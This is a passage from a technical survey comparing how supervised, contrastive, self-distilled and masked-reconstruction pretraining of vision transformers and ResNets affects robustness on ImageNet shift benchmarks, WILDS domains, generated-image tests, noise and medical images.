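Judging by their losses, contrastive learning and self-distillation should make models more robust to changes in colour, contrast and blur, while pixel reconstruction should leave them sensitive to noise and possibly weak on sketches. To test this fairly, the main comparisons below use networks that were all pretrained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1k and trained on the labels of those same images, so none had extra drawings to learn from. The networks still differ in training recipe, schedule and amount of compute, and these differences affect the results about as much as the loss does.

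### Base-size transformers

Bachmann, Mizrahi and colleagues (2022) compared four ViT-B/16 models in *MultiMAE*. The supervised model, DeiT, was trained with heavy augmentation. They used the released weights for DINO and MoCo v3, and pretrained MAE themselves for 1,600 epochs. After fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet, they tested the models on the shifted test sets without further training.

The last row shows a second supervised ViT-B, which He and colleagues trained as a baseline for MAE. All figures are accuracies in per cent, except those for ImageNet-C, which are mean corruption errors, where lower is better.

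| Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (DeiT) | 81.8 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 31.4 | 24.2 |
| DINO | 83.1 | 45.5 | 48.1 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| MoCo v3 | 82.8 | 46.2 | 48.4 | 35.6 | 33.2 |
| MAE | 83.3 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 35.5 | 35.1 |
| Supervised (He and colleagues) | 82.3 | 45.8 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 27.2 |

In the first four rows, all three self-supervised models beat DeiT by about five points on ImageNet-R, four on ImageNet-Sketch and nine or more on ImageNet-A. DINO and MoCo v3 also have lower corruption errors than DeiT on ImageNet-C, but MAE's is higher, even though it has the highest clean accuracy of the four. MAE's result fits the prediction that models trained to reconstruct pixels depend on fine detail, although an average over 15 corruptions cannot show whether noise is responsible.

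Most of this lead disappears against the second supervised model, shown in the last row. That model matches or slightly beats all three self-supervised models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and its corruption error is about the same as DINO's and MoCo v3's. It remains clearly behind only on ImageNet-A, by six to eight points.

The two supervised models have the same architecture, training images and type of objective. Their accuracy differs by half a point on clean photographs but by 5.9 points on ImageNet-R. The recipe from He and colleagues used RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, with strong weight decay and batches of 4,096 images. They also tested a moving average of the weights instead of the final weights, which raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.3%. They did not measure how each component affected accuracy on the shifted test sets, so it is unclear which one produced the gain on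 renditions.

### Comparing numbers from different papers

Comparing that last row with DINO and MoCo v3 means comparing results from two papers, which may have resized the images or computed the scores differently. Bachmann and colleagues and *SupMAE* (Liang, Li and Marculescu, 2022) both tested the official DeiT weights, which gives an idea of how much this matters. *SupMAE* reports a corruption error of 47.4 on ImageNet-C and accuracies of 45.3% on ImageNet-R, 32.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and 27.9% on ImageNet-A. Its corruption error is 2.3 points lower than Bachmann and colleagues', and its accuracies are up to 3.7 points higher.

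Fine-tuning adds more variation. For a ViT-B pretrained with DINO, He and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 82.8%, Bachmann and colleagues 83.1%, and *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2022) 83.6%. It therefore seems safest to treat the stronger supervised model as equal to DINO and MoCo v3 on corruptions and renditions, but the gap on ImageNet-A is too large to attribute to this variation.

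He and colleagues tested MAE and their own supervised model side by side. At base size, the supervised model had a lower corruption error than MAE (45.8 against 51.7) and was 1.1 points more accurate on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, even though its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. They write that supervised training performs much worse, but their example comes from the largest model size.

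### Model size changes the ranking

He and colleagues repeated the comparison at three sizes. The columns use the same units as before.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 82.3 | 45.8 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 27.2 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 82.6 | 42.3 | 50.9 | 37.5 | 29.6 |
| Supervised ViT-H | 83.1 | 41.3 | 50.3 | 38.0 | 33.1 |
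| MAE ViT-B | 83.6 | 51.7 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| MAE ViT-L | 85.9 | 41.8 | 59.9 | 45.3 | 57.1 |
| MAE ViT-H | 86.9 | 33.8 | 64.4 | 49.6 | 68.2 |

ViT-H has about seven times as many weights as ViT-B. Moving to the larger network adds less than one point on ImageNet-R for the supervised models but 16 points for MAE, which trails them at ViT-B and leads by 14 points at ViT-H. On corruptions, MAE also trails at ViT-B, but it no longer trails at ViT-L and leads by 7.5 points at ViT-H. Whether masked models are more robust than supervised ones on these test sets therefore depends on the size of the network.

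The likely reason is that large supervised transformers learn too little from 1.28 million labelled images. A label carries far less information than the hidden patches that MAE has to predict. He and colleagues saw signs of overfitting in their supervised ViT-L and ViT-H unless they averaged the weights. Without averaging, the ViT-H reached only 80.9%, less than the ViT-B. They also point out that MAE improves with size much as supervised models do when pretrained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images. That suggests the supervised loss can make use of a large network given enough data.

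#### A pair with similar clean accuracy

MAE's ViT-B and the supervised ViT-H have similar clean accuracies, 83.6% and 83.1%, so their differences under distribution shift approximate differences in effective robustness without a fitted baseline. MAE is 2.0 points worse on ImageNet-R and 3.5 points worse on ImageNet-Sketch, and its corruption error is 10.4 points higher. It leads only on ImageNet-A, by 2.8 points.

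Even MAE's lead on ImageNet-A is about what its clean accuracy would predict. Across the three supervised models, ImageNet-A accuracy rises by about seven points for each point on ImageNet. Extending that trend by half a point, to MAE's ImageNet accuracy of 83.6%, predicts about 37% on ImageNet-A, and MAE scored 35.9%. DINO and MoCo v3 are only two or three points above the trend, and results from different papers vary by that much. MAE's one remaining advantage over the stronger supervised baseline may therefore come mostly from its higher clean accuracy, to which ImageNet-A is unusually sensitive.

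The comparison is imperfect because it matches accuracy by using a far larger supervised network, which also has 14-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones. It shows that MAE's loss does not make a ViT-B more robust than supervised models of similar accuracy, but not how robust a supervised ViT-B with 83.6% accuracy would be.

#### Why the ViT-L gap cannot be split

At ViT-L, MAE is more accurate than the supervised model by 9.0 points on ImageNet-R (59.9% against 50.9%), 27.5 points on ImageNet-A and 3.3 points on clean photographs. It is unclear how much of the 9.0-point gain on ImageNet-R comes from better recognition in general and how much from robustness beyond that.

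The calculation needs the ImageNet-R score of an ordinary supervised model with 85.9% clean accuracy. No such model appears in this comparison, where the supervised models only span 82.3% to 83.1%. The answer then depends on how one extends the line:

- Between the supervised ViT-B and ViT-H, ImageNet-R accuracy rises by roughly one point per point of clean accuracy. At that rate, clean accuracy explains 3.3 of the nine points and leaves 5.7 for extra robustness.
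- Between MAE's ViT-B and ViT-L, it rises by about five points per point of clean accuracy. At that rate, an extra 3.3 points should have brought 16.5, so MAE's ViT-L would have *negative* effective robustness.

Neither slope is clearly right. The first comes from a range of less than one point, and the second assumes that supervised models would improve as MAE does. But the data do show that, with this amount of data and these recipes, MAE produces a much better ViT-L for drawings, whatever the reason.

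### Generated images with graded shifts

ImageNet-R mixes changes of style with changes of shape, viewpoint and background. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tried to isolate one change at a time, and to vary its strength, by generating the test images. They worked as follows:

1. They took 100 ImageNet classes and Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model that generates images from text. Its pictures differ somewhat from ImageNet photographs, so they learned a new text code for each class from ImageNet's own images. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the unshifted pictures from 68% to 74%.
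2. For each class and each shift, they trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's weights. It learns the difference between prompts such as "a bucket" and "a bucket in heavy snow".
3. They added the adapter to the original weights θ at an adjustable strength s, so that θ* = θ + s·θ_adapter, and generated images at six strengths from 0 to 2.5.
4. They switched the adapter on only for the last 75% of the generation steps. The early steps fix the layout, so the object mostly keeps its shape and position while its appearance changes.
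5. They removed images that no longer showed the right class, using four automatic checks based on two other networks, CLIP and DINOv2.

The result has 32,028 images at each strength. Eight of the 14 shifts are styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and pencil sketch, and the other six are weather or air conditions, such as fog and sandstorm. People checked a sample of 300 images and found three that did not show the intended class.

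The main score is relative corruption error, which is the accuracy a model loses as corruption severity rises, divided by the accuracy AlexNet loses. The table also gives absolute corruption error, which counts all errors. All the models are ViT-B/16.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 76.8% | 0.926 | 0.569 |
| Supervised ViT, ImageNet-21k | 77.7% | 0.722 | 0.460 |
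| Supervised, DeiT | 81.8% | 0.746 | 0.437 |
| Supervised, DeiT3 | 83.7% | 0.610 | 0.396 |
| DINO | 82.5% | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.2% | 0.669 | 0.379 |
| MAE | 83.7% | 0.732 | 0.386 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that more labelled data improves robustness but self-supervised pretraining improves it more. They base this on the first two rows and the last three. In those rows, the claim about self-supervised pretraining holds only for DINO and MoCo v3, since MAE's relative error is slightly worse than that of the model pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

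The DeiT3 row is a bigger problem. DeiT3 is a later supervised recipe for the same kind of transformer, and Dünkel and colleagues list it in their comparison of architectures instead of their comparison of pretraining methods. The checkpoint's name indicates that it was trained on ImageNet-1k alone, so it belongs with the other models, and its relative error of 0.610 is the lowest of all seven. Relative error ranges from 0.610 to 0.926 across the three supervised models trained on ImageNet-1k, but only from 0.636 to 0.732 across the three self-supervised ones, so a poor choice of supervised recipe raises error far more here than a poor choice of self-supervised loss.

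DINO's score is also uncertain, because it is 0.636 in the main results but 0.676 in the full list in the appendix. The higher score would put DINO level with MoCo v3.

#### The closest match

MAE and DeiT3 allow a comparison that was missing from He and colleagues' results. The two models have the same size, patch size, training images and clean accuracy (83.7%). MAE's relative error is 0.732 and DeiT3's is 0.610, which appears to clearly favor supervision.

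The raw accuracies of MAE and DeiT3 are never more than a point apart, so the fairest reading is a tie. On unshifted generated images, MAE scores 92% and DeiT3 91%. At a strength of 2.0 both score 84%, and at the maximum of 2.5 MAE scores 78% and DeiT3 79%. The relative error magnifies the difference because it measures only the loss from each model's own starting point, and the total loss is small because most of the images are easy. The absolute error even favours MAE slightly.

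The larger models repeat the pattern in He and colleagues' data, but less strongly. As the models grow, MAE's absolute error falls below DeiT3's (0.328 against 0.382 at ViT-L, and 0.303 against 0.353 at ViT-H). Their relative errors are nearly equal at ViT-L (0.571 and 0.574), and MAE's is modestly lower at ViT-H (0.542 against 0.583).

DeiT3's clean accuracy is 84.6% at ViT-L and 85.1% at ViT-H, two points above He and colleagues' supervised models of the same sizes. Supervised training on these images can therefore produce a more accurate ViT-L than theirs, so the nine-point gap on ImageNet-R probably overstates MAE's advantage over a well-trained supervised ViT-L. We can't tell by how much from DeiT3's scores on generated images.

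#### Doubts about the supervised baselines

The two weakest supervised models may have been tested unfairly. Dünkel and colleagues report clean accuracies of 76.8% and 77.7%, but *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.2% and 84.5% for what appear, from their names, to be the same two sets of weights. The gap is nearly seven points for the ImageNet-21k model, which on such a standard test suggests that one group prepared the images incorrectly. If the lower figures come from faulty preparation, the benchmark provides little evidence about whether self-supervision helps more than extra labelled data.

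At a strength of 1.0, people could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of the generated images they examined, compared with 84% at 2.5. An average over all strengths therefore includes many images that have hardly changed. For cartoons, many models fail suddenly at a strength of around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be choosing "comic book", which is an ImageNet class and would be a reasonable label for a cartoon. The filter that decides which images to keep uses DINOv2 features, so it could also favour DINO a little, although nobody seems to have checked this.

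The generated images do have something in common with real renditions. When Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated and ordinary images, its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its clean accuracy fell by two points.

### Adding labels to masked pretraining

Supervision and masking need not be alternatives. SupMAE, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed, keeps MAE's procedure but gives the encoder a second task. A small classifier averages the encoded visible patches and predicts the image's label from them. The total loss is

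L = L_reconstruction + 0.01 × L_label

SupMAE reaches 83.6% accuracy on clean images after 400 epochs of pretraining followed by fine-tuning, the same as MAE with 1,600 epochs of pretraining. Because their clean accuracy is equal, any difference between them on a shifted test set is also a difference in effective robustness. Bachmann and colleagues' MultiMAE can be compared with their own MAE in the same way, since both reach 83.3% on clean images. MultiMAE hides patches of the image, of a depth map and of a map of object categories, and reconstructs all three.

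| Model | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, He and colleagues | 51.7 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| SupMAE | 48.1 | 51.0 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| MAE, Bachmann and colleagues | 51.6 | 49.3 | 35.5 | 35.1 |
| MultiMAE | 49.1 | 50.5 | 37.1 | 33.9 |

In both pairs, the extra task lowers the corruption error and improves accuracy on renditions and sketches, but does not improve accuracy on ImageNet-A. This suggests that MAE's weakness on corruptions at base size comes from training only on reconstruction. Training the encoder to also name or outline the object encourages features that survive changes in fine detail. These results give some support to the prediction about pixel reconstruction and to the idea that hiding patches is harmless in itself.

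Both pairs have complications, however. The depth and category maps for MultiMAE came from networks trained on other datasets, so it learned indirectly from more than ImageNet-1k. SupMAE used only ImageNet's own labels, but Liang and colleagues took MAE's scores from the earlier paper instead of testing it themselves. They also list random erasing, which blanks out part of the image, in their fine-tuning recipe, and He and colleagues do not. SupMAE's lead shrinks to 1.7 points on ImageNet-R and 0.5 on ImageNet-Sketch when it is compared with Bachmann and colleagues' copy of MAE, but stays at 3.5 points on ImageNet-C.

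Liang and colleagues average the results on the four test sets, using 100 minus the corruption error for ImageNet-C. SupMAE scores 43.6, MAE 41.8 and DeiT 39.5. He and colleagues' supervised ViT-B would score 41.6 by the same formula, about the same as MAE. Nearly all of SupMAE's lead over that supervised model comes from ImageNet-A, and SupMAE's corruption error is higher (48.1, compared with 45.8 for the supervised model).

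They also removed each loss in turn, in shorter runs of 200 epochs. After fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 82.4% with reconstruction alone, 79.9% with labels alone and 83.1% with both. Labels alone did worse than ordinary supervised training, which reached 82.3%. This suggests that labels are a poor training signal when three quarters of each image is masked. They did not test these versions on shifted images, so the experiment doesn't show how much each loss contributes to robustness.

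Liang and colleagues estimated that training on a server with eight graphics processors, including any fine-tuning, takes 90 hours for He and colleagues' supervised ViT-B, 126 for SupMAE, 296 for MoCo v3 and 394 for MAE. At base size, the supervised model does about as well on renditions as MoCo v3 and MAE, with far less training time. It would probably not gain from the roughly 300 extra hours that MAE takes, since Liang and colleagues note that DeiT stops improving after about 300 epochs.

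### Preprocessing and noise

Some differences in robustness arise before the image reaches the network. Programs usually normalise the input by subtracting a fixed mean μ from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ)/σ

Different families of models normalize pixel values with different constants. Kim and colleagues noticed the effect of this when they added Gaussian noise to test images for 1,174 published models. Vision transformers pretrained with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, fell in the rankings, while comparable supervised transformers rose. The supervised models divided pixel values by 0.5, while the CLIP models divided them by about 0.26 to 0.28.

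If noise η is added to the pixels, the network receives η/σ. Noise of 0.05 becomes 0.10 in the first case and about 0.19 in the second. Let L_z be the most that the network f can amplify a change in its normalised input. Then

‖f(z + η/σ) − f(z)‖ ≤ (L_z/σ_min) ‖η‖

where σ_min is the smallest of the three standard deviations. The limit is 0.5/0.261, or 1.91 times, higher with CLIP's constants.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because dividing by a smaller number increases the picture's contrast as much as the noise, and a network could cancel the effect completely by shrinking its first-layer weights. The bound differs only if L_z stays the same. The experiments are therefore more convincing than the theorem. Kim and colleagues used each set of constants to fine-tune several ViT-B/16 backbones on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of cat and dog photographs, and then tested them with noise. The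 table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Backbone | Without noise | Noise, σ = 0.5 | Noise, CLIP's constants | Noise, ImageNet's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.7 to 93.2 | 77.3 | 70.2 | 58.4 |
| MAE | 92.7 to 93.4 | 75.2 | 72.7 | 71.9 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 94.4 to 94.9 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 87.9 |

The choice of constants changes CLIP's accuracy under noise by up to 19 points, but its clean accuracy by less than three. The range under noise is about three points for MAE, not much more than the variation between runs, and about one point for the supervised model. Constants could therefore distort a comparison that includes CLIP, but they are unlikely to explain large differences among models pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

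The table also contains some of the clearest evidence that MAE is sensitive to noise. Whichever constants the models use, the supervised model beats MAE by 14 to 16 points on noisy images, although the two are only one or two points apart on clean ones. Both learned from ImageNet-1k, but the loss may not explain the whole gap. The supervised model's training recipe also used strong augmentation and regularisation, and the model had already learned to distinguish dog breeds from ImageNet's labels.

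Wrong normalization constants might also explain the low accuracies of the two supervised baselines in Dünkel and colleagues' benchmark. Those weights require inputs normalized with a σ of 0.5, so a test program that applied ImageNet's constants to every model would have given them inputs with the wrong contrast. This is only a guess, and incorrect resizing could lower accuracy in a similar way.

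Image resolution has a more predictable effect. Kim and colleagues show that when an image is smoothed and shrunk by a factor s, the noise energy per remaining pixel falls roughly as 1/s², so shrinking from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about a third of it. In their tests, a supervised ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1k was more accurate on clean images at 384 pixels than at 224 (81.1% versus 79.2%), but less accurate under noise (60.2% versus 62.2%). In He and colleagues' largest MAE model, raising the resolution from 224 to 448 pixels similarly improved accuracy on clean photographs, renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A, but increased corruption error from 33.8 to 36.8.

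## New domains: hospitals, cameras, satellites and drawing styles

ImageNet-R and similar test sets keep ImageNet's classes, but most practical tasks have their own, such as the species that camera traps record, so developers usually fine-tune the backbone on the new task. This second round of training can overwrite much of what the backbone learned in pretraining, which may reduce or remove any effect of the pretraining objective.

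### Seven backbones on five datasets

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven backbones on Waterbirds, FMoW, Camelyon17, iWildCam and DomainNet. Four were ViT-B/16 transformers and three were ResNet-50s. They combined each backbone with five ways of training on the new task:

- ordinary training with augmentation
- Mixup
- GroupMix, their variant of Mixup that gives more weight to images from small groups
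- GroupDRO, which raises the weight of the groups with the highest loss as training proceeds
- CORAL, which adds a penalty when the features of different groups have different means or covariances

A group here is a hospital, a camera, a world region, a drawing style or a pairing of bird and background. Each of the 35 combinations has five runs on each of four datasets and three runs for each of DomainNet's six held-out styles, for a total of 1,330 models.

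The table shows the transformers after ordinary training with augmentation. The scores are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW, accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17, macro F1 on new cameras for iWildCam, and average accuracy over the held-out styles for DomainNet. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs. The first three backbones were pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

| Dataset | MoCo | MAE | Supervised | Supervised, ImageNet-21k |
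|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.7 ± 1.3 | 81.7 ± 2.0 | 76.3 ± 2.4 | 88.5 ± 0.6 |
| FMoW | 36.2 ± 1.4 | 39.1 ± 0.5 | 34.5 ± 0.8 | 37.9 ± 1.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 89.9 ± 2.1 | 93.7 ± 0.7 | 90.1 ± 1.2 | 93.9 ± 0.7 |
| iWildCam | 34.0 ± 0.5 | 28.4 ± 2.0 | 38.9 ± 0.7 | 39.0 ± 2.7 |
| DomainNet | 47.5 ± 0.1 | 43.6 ± 0.2 | 47.7 ± 0.1 | 47.4 ± 0.2 |

Comparing the three ImageNet-1k backbones in pairs on five datasets gives 15 gaps, and 11 of them are larger than the two models' standard deviations added together. The gap between MAE and the supervised model is that large on every dataset, with MAE better on Waterbirds, FMoW and Camelyon17 and worse on iWildCam and DomainNet. MoCo is too close to the supervised model to separate them on FMoW, Camelyon17 and DomainNet, and too close to MAE on Waterbirds.

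These standard deviations only measure variation across repeated fine-tuning runs. Each objective is represented by a single pretrained transformer, and the supervised one uses one recipe. Two supervised recipes differed by 5.9 points on ImageNet-R, so another checkpoint could plausibly shift a whole column of results by several points.

### Dense textures and single objects

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the type of image. Satellite pictures and tissue slides have no dominant object, and their useful detail is spread over the whole frame. They recommend a patch-based method such as MAE for these "dense" images. They think recognising objects requires the high-level features that labels teach, so for that task they recommend supervised pretraining on as much data as possible.

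Both dense datasets, FMoW and Camelyon17, support the recommendation of MAE, which scores highest of the three ImageNet-1k transformers on each under all five training methods. The size of its lead varies. On Camelyon17, MAE is 3.6 points ahead of the supervised model with ordinary training, but only 1.1 to 2.2 points with the other four methods. On FMoW, its lead is 4.6 points in the worst region but 1.7 points averaged over all regions (58.1% against 56.4%).

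The claim about labels has much weaker support. Of the three object datasets, only iWildCam clearly favours the supervised transformer, which ties with MoCo on DomainNet and comes last on Waterbirds. The ResNet-50 results also contradict the claim. MoCo's ResNet-50 beats the supervised one on iWildCam and DomainNet under all five training methods. After ordinary training, it scores 34.5 against 32.2 on iWildCam and 44.2 against 40.9 on DomainNet. If recognising objects under shift required labels, a change of architecture should not reverse the order. The supervised ResNet-50 may have had a weaker recipe, but then differences in recipe could also explain the transformers' order.

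The data better support a narrower claim, that MAE beats MoCo on both dense datasets and trails it on all three object datasets, although the Waterbirds gap is within the noise. Five datasets cannot show that density is the reason. Satellite pictures and tissue slides are also the images least like ImageNet's, so knowledge of ImageNet's objects is less useful there. Consistent with this, a backbone's ImageNet accuracy correlated with its score on shifted data for iWildCam and DomainNet but not for FMoW or Camelyon17. For the label-free backbones, Liu and colleagues used linear-probe accuracy, which is low for MAE, so the correlation may partly reflect MAE's weakness.

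DomainNet's separate styles show where the differences arise. The table gives accuracy in per cent on each.

| Held-out style | MoCo | MAE | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 65.7 | 59.6 | 68.7 |
| Clipart | 66.8 | 61.8 | 67.5 |
| Paintings | 54.5 | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| Sketches | 56.4 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| Infographics | 24.2 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Quick doodles | 17.3 | 17.4 | 17.6 |

MoCo and the supervised model tie on average, but the supervised model is three points better on photographs and MoCo is 1.7 points better on sketches. MAE trails on almost everything, and by the most on photographs, so a particular weakness on drawings does not explain its low average. All three do about equally badly on doodles made of a few strokes.

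### MAE and the camera traps

MAE's worst result is on iWildCam, where it scores 10.5 points below the supervised transformer on new cameras. It also does badly on familiar cameras, with a macro F1 of 44.3, compared with 51.1 for MoCo and 53.6 for the supervised model. A straight line fitted to the other six backbones predicts that a model scoring 44.3 on familiar cameras will score 28.4 on new ones. MAE scored exactly 28.4, so its effective robustness by this measure is zero. It learned the task less well than the other two models, but its score fell about as much on new cameras as the other backbones' results would predict.

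Short fine-tuning could explain MAE's uneven results. Liu and colleagues kept the benchmarks' own schedules, which last 12 epochs on iWildCam, 50 on FMoW and 200 on Waterbirds. DomainNet training stops after 5,000 steps of 160 images each. MAE's features work poorly with a linear classifier until fine-tuning changes them, so a short schedule should hurt MAE more than the others. As this explanation predicts, MAE trails on iWildCam and DomainNet and does better on FMoW and Waterbirds.

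A badly chosen learning rate is a less likely cause, because the search for iWildCam covered nine values. But the datasets with short schedules also most resemble ImageNet's object recognition, where supervised features have an advantage. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune MAE on iWildCam for 50 or 100 epochs, a test that would separate the effect of the short schedule from that of the similarity to ImageNet.

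### A different objective or more labelled images

The same experiments compare the effect of the objective with that of adding labelled data. The first column below gives the gap between the best and worst ImageNet-1k transformers. The others give the change in score when supervised pretraining moves from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k. All figures are in points, after ordinary training.

| Dataset | Best minus worst objective | ImageNet-21k, ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, ResNet-50 |
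|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 8.4 | +12.2 | +2.2 |
| FMoW | 4.6 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 3.8 | +3.8 | +8.2 |
| iWildCam | 10.5 | +0.1 | +8.7 |
| DomainNet | 4.1 | −0.3 | +8.9 |

For the transformer, choosing the wrong objective lowers performance by at least as much as 13 million extra labelled images raise it, except on Waterbirds. On the other four datasets, the best transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1k roughly matches or beats the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k. However, the best objective is MAE on two of these datasets and supervision on the other two, so a developer would need to know which to pick.

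The ResNet-50 gains much more from ImageNet-21k than the transformer does on three datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers need less labelled data than ResNets. But the ImageNet-21k ResNet-50 came from a separate project with its own training recipe, so the extra images may not explain the whole gain.

The best DomainNet result that Liu and colleagues report, 52.1% for the ImageNet-21k transformer trained with CORAL, is probably wrong. The six style scores they list for that model average 49.2%, below the 49.8% for the ImageNet-21k ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

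### Few labelled examples

Camelyon17's training set has about 300,000 labelled patches, more than many hospitals could provide. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues tested backbones with far fewer labels. They used 1, 5 or about 13 images per class on ImageNet, between 1,370 and 25,931 images on iWildCam, and between 1,500 and 15,000 patches per class on Camelyon17. For this comparison, they froze each backbone and trained only a classifier on top.

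The table shows accuracy in per cent for ViT-B/16 backbones, averaged over classes and the three amounts of labelled data. MSN, the method from *Masked Siamese Networks*, matches a partly hidden view of an image to a complete one without reconstructing pixels.

| Backbone | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, familiar hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
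| DINO | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| MSN | 24.8 | 19.7 | 86.4 | 78.8 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 22.3 | 18.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 16.8 | 16.9 | 85.2 | 81.1 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that no backbone or model size is best in every case. On ImageNet's shifted test sets, the base-size MSN scores 22.8%, compared with 22.0% for DINO. The small MSN transformer does best on new cameras, and the small DINO transformer does best at the new hospital, with 85.1%.

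Some of these changes in rank mean very little. On new cameras, the four label-free transformers all score between 19.6% and 20.0%, and even the best-performing methods in the study varied by up to two points between runs. The Camelyon17 differences are larger. MSN and DINO are almost equal at familiar hospitals, but MSN is 5.5 points worse at the new one. In-distribution accuracy is a poor predictor of shifted accuracy on this dataset, as Miller and colleagues had also found. A fitted line explains only half the variation (R² = 0.50), compared with 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.96 on iWildCam.

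The iWildCam result differs from that of Liu and colleagues, whose supervised transformer beat the contrastive one by 4.9 points on new cameras. Here DINO is slightly ahead of the supervised model on new cameras and five points ahead on familiar ones. The studies differ in the label-free method, the supervised weights, the amount of labelled data, the score and whether the backbone was frozen, so the cause is unclear. But supervised pretraining is evidently not better for recognising animals in every setting. The comparison leaves out MAE, so it does not test pixel reconstruction.

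### Newer tests on medical images and street scenes

If masked pretraining suits dense images in general, MAE should do well when trained on tissue slides from the start. In *Pretext Matters*, Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on the same five million patches from 9,498 slides, using MAE, DINOv3 or I-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden blocks instead of their pixels. They then froze each backbone and trained a classifier that combines the features of many patches into one diagnosis.

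The table gives the area under the ROC curve in per cent. For two classes, this is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | MAE | DINOv3 | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type, first collection | 77.1 | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Lung cancer type, second collection | 63.8 | 82.9 | 57.4 |
| Breast cancer subtype | 49.2 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
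| Ovarian cancer subtype | 73.5 | 92.0 | 55.2 |
| Prostate cancer grade | 81.9 | 87.0 | 64.0 |

On tissue images, DINOv3 beats MAE by 5 to 19 points on every task. On 4.7 million ultrasound frames, MAE comes last on all eight tasks, and DINOv3 and I-JEPA share first place between them. Ivezić and colleagues argue that pixel reconstruction uses capacity on noise and fine detail that have no diagnostic value.

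This counts against a general rule that masked pretraining suits dense textures, but it does not overturn the Camelyon17 result. The backbones were frozen, which puts MAE at a disadvantage, whereas Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs. DINOv3 also includes a masked loss, so the comparison is between predicting pixels and predicting features, rather than between masking and no masking. Each method ran with its published settings, and I-JEPA's near-chance scores suggest that those settings did not suit tissue slides. The tests also measure how useful the features are for new tasks, not specifically how well a finished classifier performs on slides from an unfamiliar hospital.

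*3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) reports a similar result. It compares two versions of a model for three-dimensional head scans, one pretrained with DINO and the other with MAE. The DINO version did better on all of the study's datasets.

*MC-PanDA++* (2026) trains models to outline and name everything in a street scene, using labelled images from one domain, such as computer-generated streets, and unlabelled images from another. The score, panoptic quality, combines recognition with the accuracy of the outlines. Averaged over three seeds, a ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO on ImageNet-1k scored 4.2 points higher than a supervised one pretrained on the same images, and 2.5 points higher than a supervised one pretrained on ImageNet-21k. In a separate comparison of five backbones, MAE was the weakest, but the others included DINOv2 and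 DINOv3, which were pretrained on far more images. Because training included unlabelled images of the new domain, these results don't show how the models would perform on a domain they had never seen.

### Poor extrapolation and dataset bias

A classifier can fail in a new domain for two reasons. It may fail to extrapolate to something its training images never showed, such as night-time photographs after training only on daytime ones. Or it may have learned a shortcut from a bias in the training images. If 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, a network can use the setting to guess the animal, and will then fail on outdoor cats even though it saw some in training. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps with extrapolation but does not remove dataset bias.

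They begin with a proof for a simple case. A linear classifier with weights w learns from inputs x with labels y of 1 or −1 by minimising the logistic loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

The training inputs vary only within some subspace W of all possible inputs. If gradient descent starts from pretrained weights w₀, it converges to

ŵ = w\* + P w₀

where w\* depends only on the training data, and P w₀ is the part of w₀ at right angles to W.

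Each gradient step is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it can only change the weights w along directions in W, the span of those inputs. Suppose one feature measures the graininess of night-time photographs and is zero in every training image. The gradient for that feature's weight is then always zero, so the weight keeps its pretrained value, which affects predictions on night-time images. If the training set does include night-time images, gradient descent sets the weight from the data, and its starting value no longer matters. A better starting point therefore cannot undo a bias visible in the training images.

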